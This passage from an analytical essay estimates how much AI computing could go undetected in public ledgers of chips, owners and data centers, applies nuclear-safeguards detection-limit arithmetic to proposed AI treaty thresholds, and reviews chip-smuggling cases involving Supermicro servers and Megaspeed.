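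The estimate for Anthropic depends on a figure from its competitor OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own power. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, perhaps because it added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. The best check is an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, where Epoch AI estimates that 470,000 H100e were in place by the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

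For Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned. It estimates that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running and that DeepMind had 46% of those. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud, but cloud customers also use DeepMind's models, and Google's search and advertising systems need chips too. The share used by Meta's AI lab is also hard to estimate, because Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI describes its range for that lab's share as "vibe-sy".

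These intervals are wide enough to hide a large project inside a well-known company. DeepMind's is 1.5 million H100e wide, so a secret project at Google using 500,000 H100e wouldn't show up in these estimates, even if outsiders knew exactly how many chips Google owned. Epoch AI also estimates only the computing available to each developer, not how much of it sits idle, so its estimates couldn't reveal somebody using idle chips.

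The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of what was running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter. The ledger lists no user for the other 10 million or so.

### Data centers

Epoch AI builds the fourth ledger, which covers data centers, from news reports, satellite images and permits. Occasionally a company reveals which chips a site has and how many. More often, the ledger's *Methodology* starts with the site's cooling equipment. The number and size of the cooling units, or of their fans, indicate how much heat they can remove, and Epoch AI uses this to estimate how much power the computing equipment draws. It then assumes that the site has the chips its owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

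Suppose the cooling equipment implies 100 megawatts for computing. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so the site could hold about 48,000 of them, worth 121,000 H100e. If the site has Hoppers instead, which need about 1,450 watts each, it could hold about 69,000 chips, worth 69,000 H100e. Even with the power exactly right, guessing the wrong generation could leave the true capacity more than 40% below the estimate. The power is uncertain too, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

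Epoch AI also uses data from one ledger to build another. It counts SpaceXAI's chips from the sites in this ledger, and it uses the ownership ledger to guess which chips are at other sites. It takes care to avoid circular estimates, but agreement between two ledgers is still weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

Coverage of sites has improved a lot. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then. The same 2.5 million would be only about 12% of the later total of 20.2 million. By September 2026 the hub covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. By late November it covered 99 sites, and Epoch AI put the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis,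 at nearly 1.5 million H100e. On December 3 the hub's estimated share of the world's AI computing was 46%.

The 46% figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, because Epoch AI has to estimate both the computing at the sites and the world total. Even when outsiders know where a site is, they often can't tell who uses it, because the terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing at a particular site are often secret.

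The amount of computing at unknown locations has probably grown even as coverage tripled. In November 2025 it was about 12.5 million H100e. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, between 30 and 40 million H100e were running by early December 2026, depending on the lag. The 54% that Epoch AI has not located would then be 16 to 22 million. The interval for coverage is wide enough that the amount could instead have fallen, but only if coverage is around 60% or more.

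Much of this computing is probably in data centers that are too small or too obscure for Epoch AI to have covered yet. Epoch AI puts the biggest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A single site just under that size, filled with GB200s, could hold nearly 120,000 H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

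## How large must a hidden load be before the totals reveal it?

At the accuracy of today's public ledgers, a hidden load would probably have to reach several million H100e before anyone could reliably detect it from the world totals. This threshold comes from a calculation that nuclear inspectors have used for decades. It requires only an estimate of the error in the remainder and a decision about how many misses and false alarms to accept.

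### The detection limit

Outsiders should expect some remainder even if nobody is hiding anything. Errors in the estimates will move it above or below its expected value, and the usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation (σ). If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the remainder will be more than 1.645σ above its expected value in 5% of cases, so outsiders who want a 5% false-alarm rate should set the alarm at that threshold.

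A hidden load raises the remainder by its own size. If the load is exactly 1.645σ, the remainder is as likely to fall below the alarm line as above it, so the test misses half the time. To cut the misses to 5%, the load has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A 90% interval extends 1.645σ on each side of the estimate. The detection limit, 3.29σ, is therefore the full width of that interval, so it is easy to read off published estimates.

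If the stock is 20 million H100e and outsiders know it to within 15%, with no error in what they trace, the 90% interval is 17 to 23 million. The detection limit is then 6 million H100e, more than Google had at the end of 2025. The assumed 15% is not pessimistic. Epoch AI's intervals for particular chips are much wider, although errors in the estimates for different chips should partly cancel in the total.

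Smaller loads have little effect on the test. Detecting 660,000 H100e, an estimate of the computing smuggled into China by the end of 2025, would require a standard deviation of about 200,000, or 1% of the stock. With a 15% error, the standard deviation is 1.8 million, and a hidden load of 660,000 would set off the alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no hidden load. Someone who initially thought such a load was as likely as not would, after an alarm, put the odds at two to one in favor of its existence.

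Accepting more errors lowers the limit, though not by very much. The last column assumes the same stock and the same 15% error.

| False alarms | Misses | Limit in standard deviations | Limit (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 3.1 million |
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 3.0 million |
| 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 6.0 million |
| 1% | 5% | 3.97 | 7.2 million |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.74 | 8.6 million |

If outsiders repeat a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows. Over twenty quarterly tests with independent errors, it reaches 64%.

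Errors in tracing raise the limit further. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the traced amount were also uncertain by 3 million, the remainder would be uncertain by 4.2 million and the limit would be 8.5 million. But some errors appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel. For example, the ownership ledger assigns all TPUs to Google, so overestimating TPU production raises the world total and Google's holdings equally and leaves the remainder unchanged. Outsiders may therefore know the remainder without a known owner somewhat more accurately than the total. This cancellation helps much less with the remainder without a known site, because much of the evidence about sites comes from cooling equipment and permits.

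The expected remainder is harder to estimate because nobody has measured it. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million of the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner would stay unexplained after tracing, which implies that ordinary owners hold around 3.5 million. If that were exactly right, the remainder would be a million above its expected value, while the alarm line in the example is at 3 million. But nobody has done the tracing needed to test the 3.5 million figure, and any error in it should count toward σ too.

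### How growth turns delays into errors

Growth can increase the percentage error itself, because outsiders see chips being sold at one time and running at another.

Suppose that the stock of chips sold grows by a factor of g every year, and that every chip starts running t years after its sale. The chips running today are the ones that had been sold t years ago, which is today's total divided by g^t. So the share of the stock that has been sold but isn't running yet is

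1 − g^(−t)

Outsiders who don't know whether that delay exists don't know whether this share of the stock is running. The same formula therefore gives the error from misjudging the delay by t, as a share of the larger of the two possible figures.

| Yearly growth | Lag wrong by one month | By one quarter | By two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| 2.5-fold | 7.4% | 20% | 37% |
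| 3-fold | 8.7% | 24% | 42% |

When the stock triples each year, an error of one quarter in the lag makes 24% of it uncertain, compared with 4.5% when it grows by 20% a year. Epoch AI's estimates give similar figures. The first quarter of lag reduces the stock sold by 20%, and the second reduces the remainder by 25%.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to 6 months. At threefold growth, between 58% and 87% of 20 million H100e would then be running, or 11.5 to 17.4 million. If we also assume that this range is a 90% interval, the detection limit from the lag alone is 5.9 million. In a market growing 1.2-fold, the same uncertainty about the lag would give a limit of 1.3 million. Adding a 15% error in the number of chips sold raises the limit in the faster-growing market to about 7.3 million, or half of what was running.

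To keep the error from the lag to 1% of the stock, outsiders would have to know the average lag to within about three days at threefold growth, or 20 days at 1.2-fold growth. Nobody outside the industry has evidence nearly that precise.

Outsiders can avoid this error by comparing sales with deliveries to named owners, whether or not the chips are running, but then they can't tell a chip in use from one in a warehouse. Comparing sales with data centers or electricity use always includes the lag.

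### Forecasts

Some outsiders have no count of uses to compare with sales, so they can only check whether sales exceed a forecast. This test is weaker in a fast-growing market.

At the growth rates in Epoch AI's trend interval, a stock of 20 million H100e would reach between 54 and 82 million in a year. The detection limit is the width of that range, 28 million. If outsiders could predict that a slower market would grow by 15% to 25%, the stock would reach 23 to 25 million and the limit would be 2 million.

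Even 28 million is probably too low. The interval describes uncertainty about the average growth rate over several years, and growth in any single year can be far from that average. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew around 70% a year. Even a forecast based on the correct long-run average would have been badly wrong about 2023.

The trend may also be changing. Epoch AI roughly guessed in May 2026 that 70% growth in AI spending would mean two- to threefold growth in computing, since chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. That would put the total at 40 to 60 million H100e at the end of 2026, mostly below the bottom of the trend interval. If legitimate users end the year with 53 million H100e, an outsider who had extended the central 3.3-fold trend would have expected 66 million. A covert buyer could then add 13 million,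 as much as the whole world bought in 2025, and the total would match the forecast.

Shorter forecasts have smaller errors. Over one quarter, 20 million H100e would grow to between 25.6 and 28.5 million under the same trend interval, so the detection limit is about 2.8 million. Real quarters are less regular, and Broadcom once doubled its shipments of computing power in a single quarter. A bigger objection is that restarting the forecast every quarter from the latest total builds any existing hidden load into the baseline. If a covert buyer adds a little each quarter, only the latest purchase can then appear as a surplus.

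### Hidden loads that grow

Suppose a hidden load equals the 6 million limit at the end of 2025, the stock triples every year, and outsiders' error stays at 15%. The table shows the chance that a yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the load.

| Hidden load | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 million | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Doubles every year | 95% | 71% | 43% |
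| Triples every year | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A project competing with the leading AI developers would have to be in or near the bottom row. OpenAI's computing grew faster than the world's stock in 2025, so a covert rival trying to keep up with it would become easier to find. The top row fits a project with a fixed goal, such as training one model with a dangerous ability and running some copies of it.

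Reaching a fixed goal also takes less computing as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart use, and the stock also triples each year, the smallest worrying load falls to a third of its size each year while the smallest detectable load triples. The ratio of the detectable load to the worrying one then grows ninefold a year. Both rates are rough and may not last, but the ratio would still grow if each trend were much slower.

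However, growth doesn't make old records less accurate. Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips through October 2025 won't change, and later disclosures can only improve outsiders' estimates of them. If outsiders eventually knew the number of Hoppers to within 5% (assumed), the limit for a shortfall among 4 million of them would be 400,000 chips, however many newer chips the world had bought since. This works only if outsiders can count the Hoppers in use separately from other chips. At present they often guess which chips a site has from its opening date, and resold or retired chips would add further errors. Still, this is a reason to count each generation of chips separately rather than rely on one world total.

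### How nuclear inspectors do it

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under its safeguards agreements, the IAEA checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. At each plant the operator takes the opening inventory, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a measurement of what is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

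MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

This is the nuclear equivalent of the remainder. The IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium that is 8 kilograms, including an allowance for losses in manufacturing.

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, are the hardest plants to check. Material sticks to pipes, settles in tanks and leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error. For a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, the IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1% of the material, based on operating experience in the 1970s. For a uranium enrichment plant the figure is 0.2%, and for stored waste it is 25%.

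An error of 1% is good measurement, but large plants handle tonnes of plutonium. The best-known calculation is by Marvin Miller of MIT, who studied Japan's planned Rokkasho plant in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives Miller's result and the IAEA formula behind it:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

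This is the same 3.29 as before, because the IAEA also assumed 5% false alarms and 95% detection. For Rokkasho, which would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Miller calculated a detection limit of 246 kilograms of plutonium. That implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. One percent of that throughput is 75 kilograms, or more than nine significant quantities, and the detection limit is more than 30 significant quantities.

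The alarm threshold would be half the limit, or 123 kilograms. If somebody took 8 kilograms in a year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) repeats Miller's figure and adds that the expected 1% uncertainty had not improved since 1990.

To catch 660,000 hidden H100e, people who count chips from outside would need to estimate the world's stock of AI chips with an error of about 1%. The IAEA expects the same accuracy when a reprocessing plant accounts for its plutonium, but there it has the operator's books, its own samples and inspectors on the premises, all of which outside observers of AI chips lack.

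In one respect, chips ought to be easier to account for than nuclear material. The IAEA distinguishes material in bulk, such as powders and liquids, from countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. A plant that handles only items should have a MUF of zero, and any other result indicates a mistake that needs investigating. Chips are also items, and somebody with a complete list of serial numbers could count them with almost no error. But outsiders estimate the number of chips from revenue and average prices, so their errors are more typical of a plant that handles liquids.

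The nuclear record also shows how long it can take to find an ordinary explanation for missing material. In January 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had, since 1977, measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it had supposedly received, or about 25 significant quantities. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely. At a nearby fuel factory, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and two years later had reduced the figure to less than 10 kilograms.

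Kuperman and colleagues write that inspectors in such cases must either report a possible diversion, which may well be a false alarm, or wait until they are sure, which is too late to give the timely warning that safeguards exist to provide. The IAEA's expert advisers recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms interrupt a plant's work and may lead operators to ignore alarms or switch them off. In 2005, however, Lyman argued for accepting more false alarms. People had tolerated much stricter airport security since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he thought plutonium deserved at least as much caution.

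The right false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement, from requesting clarification, to investigating particular sites or staff more closely, to temporarily shutting down the suspect's computing clusters. A false-alarm rate of 20% seems fine if an alarm leads only to questions and a few more satellite images, but it would be intolerable if each alarm shut down clusters worth billions of dollars. Even with a 20% rate for each kind of error, the detection limit in the chip example is still 3.1 million H100e. Better data would lower that limit more than tolerating more errors would.

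When the IAEA found that it couldn't reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at large plants, it once took the less helpful step of adopting a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. According to Lyman, the looser goal had disappeared from the agency's revised criteria by 1991, and the original goal remained, although accounting alone couldn't achieve it. The IAEA supplements the accounts with seals, cameras, short-notice inspections and, in many countries, wider access to look for undeclared sites.

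### More frequent balances

Miller also considered more frequent accounting, which reduces the error because the throughput in the formula is the amount of material handled between two inventories. At Rokkasho's planned rate, a week's throughput would be about 144 kilograms of plutonium, and the formula gives a limit of 4.7 kilograms. This fits Miller's finding that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. The practical alternative is to measure material while it is still moving through the plant, which introduces new errors.

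Frequent balances help much less against slow theft. Somebody could take 8 kilograms over a year by removing only about 150 grams a week, a small fraction of the error in a weekly balance. CNIC's *Data*, a citizens' group's summary of Japan's plutonium stocks, similarly notes that MUF can be less than one significant quantity each year but exceed that amount over several years.

The usual remedy is a cumulative-sum test. It keeps a running total of how far each period's remainder is above its expected value, often after subtracting a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold. A steady loss keeps pushing the total up, while random errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative.

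How well this works depends on whether the errors are random. If each week's error at Rokkasho were independent of the others, the standard deviation for a year would be about 10 kilograms instead of 75, and the limit for the year would fall from 246 kilograms to 34, which is still more than four significant quantities. But if an instrument reads 1% too high every week, the errors accumulate over the 52 weeks, the limit is 246 kilograms again, and the test may be unable to distinguish the miscalibration from a slow, steady theft.

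The same arithmetic applies to chips. If chipmakers sell 4 million H100e in a quarter and outsiders know this to within 15%, the limit for chips that go missing in that quarter is 1.2 million, well below the 6 million for the whole stock. If the chips go missing gradually over a year in which sales total 13 million, the yearly limit is about 2 million when the quarterly errors are independent and 3.9 million when they are the same every quarter.

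The second figure is probably closer to the truth. The bug that Epoch AI found in its price model affected two years of estimates in the same direction. Some of its quarterly figures are also not separate measurements, because for some chips Epoch AI starts with sales for fiscal quarters, half-years or whole years and spreads them evenly to fit calendar quarters. Running a quarterly test adds no information when the quarterly figure is a yearly figure divided by four.

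Shorter periods also make errors about the lag matter more. If outsiders are wrong by a month about when chips start running, they put a third of a quarter's chips in the wrong quarter. In this example that is 1.3 million H100e, which is more than the limit for the quarter. A cumulative-sum test removes most of this error, because chips that arrive late look missing in one quarter and appear as a surplus in the next. Chips that never arrive stay missing from the running total. The latest quarter will always contain some timing error, which grows with sales, so outsiders would have to wait a quarter or two before they could interpret a shortfall.

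The 2005 accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant shows how long that wait can be. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for roughly eight months. Thorp's operator and European inspectors had said in 2001 that "near real time" accounting was fully operational there. The accountants were the first to spot the problem, from a mismatch between the plutonium shipped and received, while several of the plant's safety indicators weren't working. But by then the loss had reached 24 significant quantities, even though no one was trying to hide it.

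### What agreements would want to catch

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Three set thresholds for the size of a cluster. The lowest is in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit those above 10^19. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the corresponding thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20.

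Dividing each threshold by 2 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly what an H100 can perform at 8-bit precision, gives the number of chips. That number would double if the proposals meant 16-bit operations. The last column gives the largest error, as a 90% interval, at which outsiders could still find one cluster of that size in a world total of 20 million H100e.

| Threshold | Size (H100e) | Largest tolerable error |
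|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (monitored) | 16 | 8, or 1 part in 2.5 million |
| 10^17 operations per second (regulated) | about 50 | 25, or 1 part in 800,000 |
| 10^18 (regulated) | about 500 | 250, or 1 part in 80,000 |
| 10^19 (prohibited) | about 5,000 | 2,500, or 1 part in 8,000 |
| 10^20 (prohibited) | about 50,000 | 25,000, or 1 part in 800 |

Even the highest of these thresholds is less than 1% of the 6 million limit. Baker and colleagues do not propose a specific threshold, but they aim to verify uses of thousands of chips over several months, which is near the 5,000 line.

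Four proposals also prohibit training runs above a total number of operations, which they set between 10^24 and 10^27. These limits don't translate into a single cluster size, because a developer can stay inconspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. If a run lasts 90 days and the chips achieve half their peak speed, 10^24 operations require about 130 H100s and 10^27 require about 130,000. The larger cluster would be a major industrial project, yet in the example it would change the world total by less than a tenth of the standard deviation.

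Totals are more useful for smaller populations of chips. With a 15% error, the detection limit is 30% of the stock, so outsiders could expect to find a hidden cluster of 50,000 H100e in a country with no more than about 170,000 in total, or one of 5,000 in a country with about 17,000. They would also have to track chips crossing the border, which a world total doesn't require. To find 16 H100s this way, the population could be no larger than about 50, and counting the chips directly would be easier.

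## What does chip smuggling to China show about missing hardware?

Chip smuggling into China is the best real test so far of whether anyone notices a large stock of chips missing from the public records. People have noticed it because prosecutors, reporters and inspectors found cases by looking at particular companies and deals, not because of world totals. Researchers have extrapolated from those cases to estimate the total number of smuggled chips.

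### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's AI computing. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US rules generally allow.

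Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from the chips diverted out of the legitimate supply chain and from the chips that reach users in China. For the diversion estimate, it lists twelve cases from indictments and press reports, totaling about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power, one involving servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI discounts the cases for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has been detected.

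The midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions give a rough version of the calculation. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the 141,000 H100e in the Supermicro case reached China, and between none and all of the 111,000 in the Megaspeed case. Adding the ten smaller cases brings the midpoint total to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes the reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If that is 25% of all smuggled compute, the full amount is about 600,000 H100e. The full model gives a median of 530,000.

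The 25% is mostly a guess. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end), and the rough calculation then gives anything from 1.5 million down to 190,000. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the diversion estimate can't show that most smuggling goes unnoticed, because Epoch AI assumed that at the start.

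The resale estimate is a partial check on the assumed 25% detection rate, since it doesn't use that rate. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. It then adds chips that users get without going through a vendor, which it estimates at about 18% of the total, for a total of about 145,000. Over both years, the full resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. If the median is right, the 150,000 H100e in the known cases are about 22% of all smuggling, close to the assumed 25%, but across the interval that share ranges from about 7% to 65%.

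Epoch AI thinks most chips go through vendors, partly because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because a scheme without middlemen has fewer people who might reveal it and is therefore less likely to become known.

To combine the estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random value from each and takes a weighted average. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging raises the median to 660,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if errors in the two estimates are mostly independent. Both estimates depend heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

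Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. This seems a little too confident, because Epoch's own interval extends below 300,000. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in warehouses outside China, the alleged total falls to about 170,000.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures. Grunewald and Fist, at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, with medians in H100e and 90% intervals in brackets. The medians don't add up exactly, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians.

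| Year | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved newer, faster chips. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and their sales largely from CNAS. The main independent evidence is the list of diversion cases, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for most of it.

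None of these estimates extends past 2025. Epoch AI is unsure whether smuggling has grown since then, because export controls have loosened on paper and authorities have disrupted several large operations.

### What exposed the chips

No one could have detected smuggling on this scale from world totals, because the median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about a ninth of the 6 million H100e detection limit in the earlier example. Epoch AI's standard ownership figures presumably still count most smuggled chips under "other", and 660,000 H100e would be about a fifth of that category. Users can turn on a separate estimate that assigns the smuggled chips to China.

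The largest smuggling case to reach court looked from outside like ordinary growth, because many legitimate AI companies were also increasing their orders very fast. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants had many of these servers sent on to China without a license, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At the ratio of computing to dollars that Epoch AI uses for the whole case, those $510 million of servers amount to about 29,000 H100e, less than the world bought in an average day of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the buyer was already the manufacturer's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with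 $99.7 million in revenue.

These are allegations, though one defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune. The manufacturer is widely believed to be Supermicro, which points out that it is not a defendant. It has dismissed the contractor and cut ties with the other two men.

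The public learned of the case late. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, but the scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment. At the trend rate, the world's stock of AI computing grows more than tenfold in that time. The Commerce Department had noticed something earlier and put a hold on shipments to the buyer, and Epoch AI points to the long gap between that hold and the indictment. Researchers who rely on public evidence therefore learn about a case well after the government does.

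Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors say the defendants tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later a Commerce Department inspector, after the servers had gone to China. An inspector has to count the machines and also check that they are the right ones.

Other cases came to light because people talked. In Singapore, an anonymous tip-off led police to investigate servers shipped to Malaysia, according to The Vibes' *Singapore probing if servers shipped to Malaysia contained barred chips* (2025). Reporters investigated China's resale market by contacting sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11 vendors. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, which probably made the sellers more willing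 to talk.

The number of prosecutions is still growing. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore charged another executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

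### One company's missing chips

In the Megaspeed case, outsiders found a gap by comparing two counts of chips, as nuclear inspectors do with material at a single plant. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online, and the chips were worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, were therefore missing from Nvidia's count. Epoch AI converts them to about 111,000 H100e, assuming most are Blackwells.

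The table compares this gap with the same chips in the world total. For Megaspeed, it uses independent errors of 15% in the import count and the site count. The world column reuses the earlier example, and the last row uses a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Megaspeed | World, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 136,000 chips | 20 million H100e |
| Gap | 50,000 chips | 111,000 H100e |
| Gap as a share of the total | 37% | 0.6% |
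| Detection limit | 48,000 chips | 6 million H100e |
| Chance that the gap sets off an alarm | 96% | 5.7% |

With the same percentage error, the gap is therefore obvious at one company but undetectable worldwide. Customs records and on-site counts probably have errors smaller than 15%, which would make the comparison for Megaspeed even stronger.

Smuggling is one possible explanation for a gap this large. Another is that some of the chips were in transit or in storage. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If those chips are part of the 136,000 and arrived after Nvidia's count, they explain about a third of the gap. If the 136,000 doesn't include them, the gap may be larger than 50,000.

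Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but didn't say how many chips it found. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on their statements.

Nvidia's own records may have been part of the problem. It sells most of its data-center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so it doesn't always know what a customer has. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually did. In November 2025 Nvidia had said that its inventory checks found everything where it should be. If it was checking the sites against an incomplete list of sales, the two could have matched even though 50,000 chips were missing from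 both. This is speculation, but the undercount is about the same size as the number of chips missing from the sites.

Nvidia also says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300 imports. It says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. If the customs records are right, the ban didn't stop new chips from reaching Megaspeed.

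Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia says investigators "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims last year. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If done carefully, the census could mostly settle whether chips were illicitly transferred.

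The US government is evidently still investigating. The Justice Department said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had opened an investigation in 2024, after monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed the next month with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. No one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reports that prosecutors have since sought information from Nvidia about Megaspeed and the diverted Supermicro servers. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported hardware it had imported.

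The two big cases appear to be separate, so Epoch AI probably hasn't counted the same chips twice. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never a customer, according to *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026).

### How far the lessons carry over

The advantage of checking a single company should apply to any hidden use that involves missing chips. Outsiders who can count a company's purchases and its machines can find a gap that better world totals are unlikely to reveal. But they need to know which company to check, and the Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed a year before Bloomberg published the gap. Checking every company would produce many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of 200 honest companies on average.

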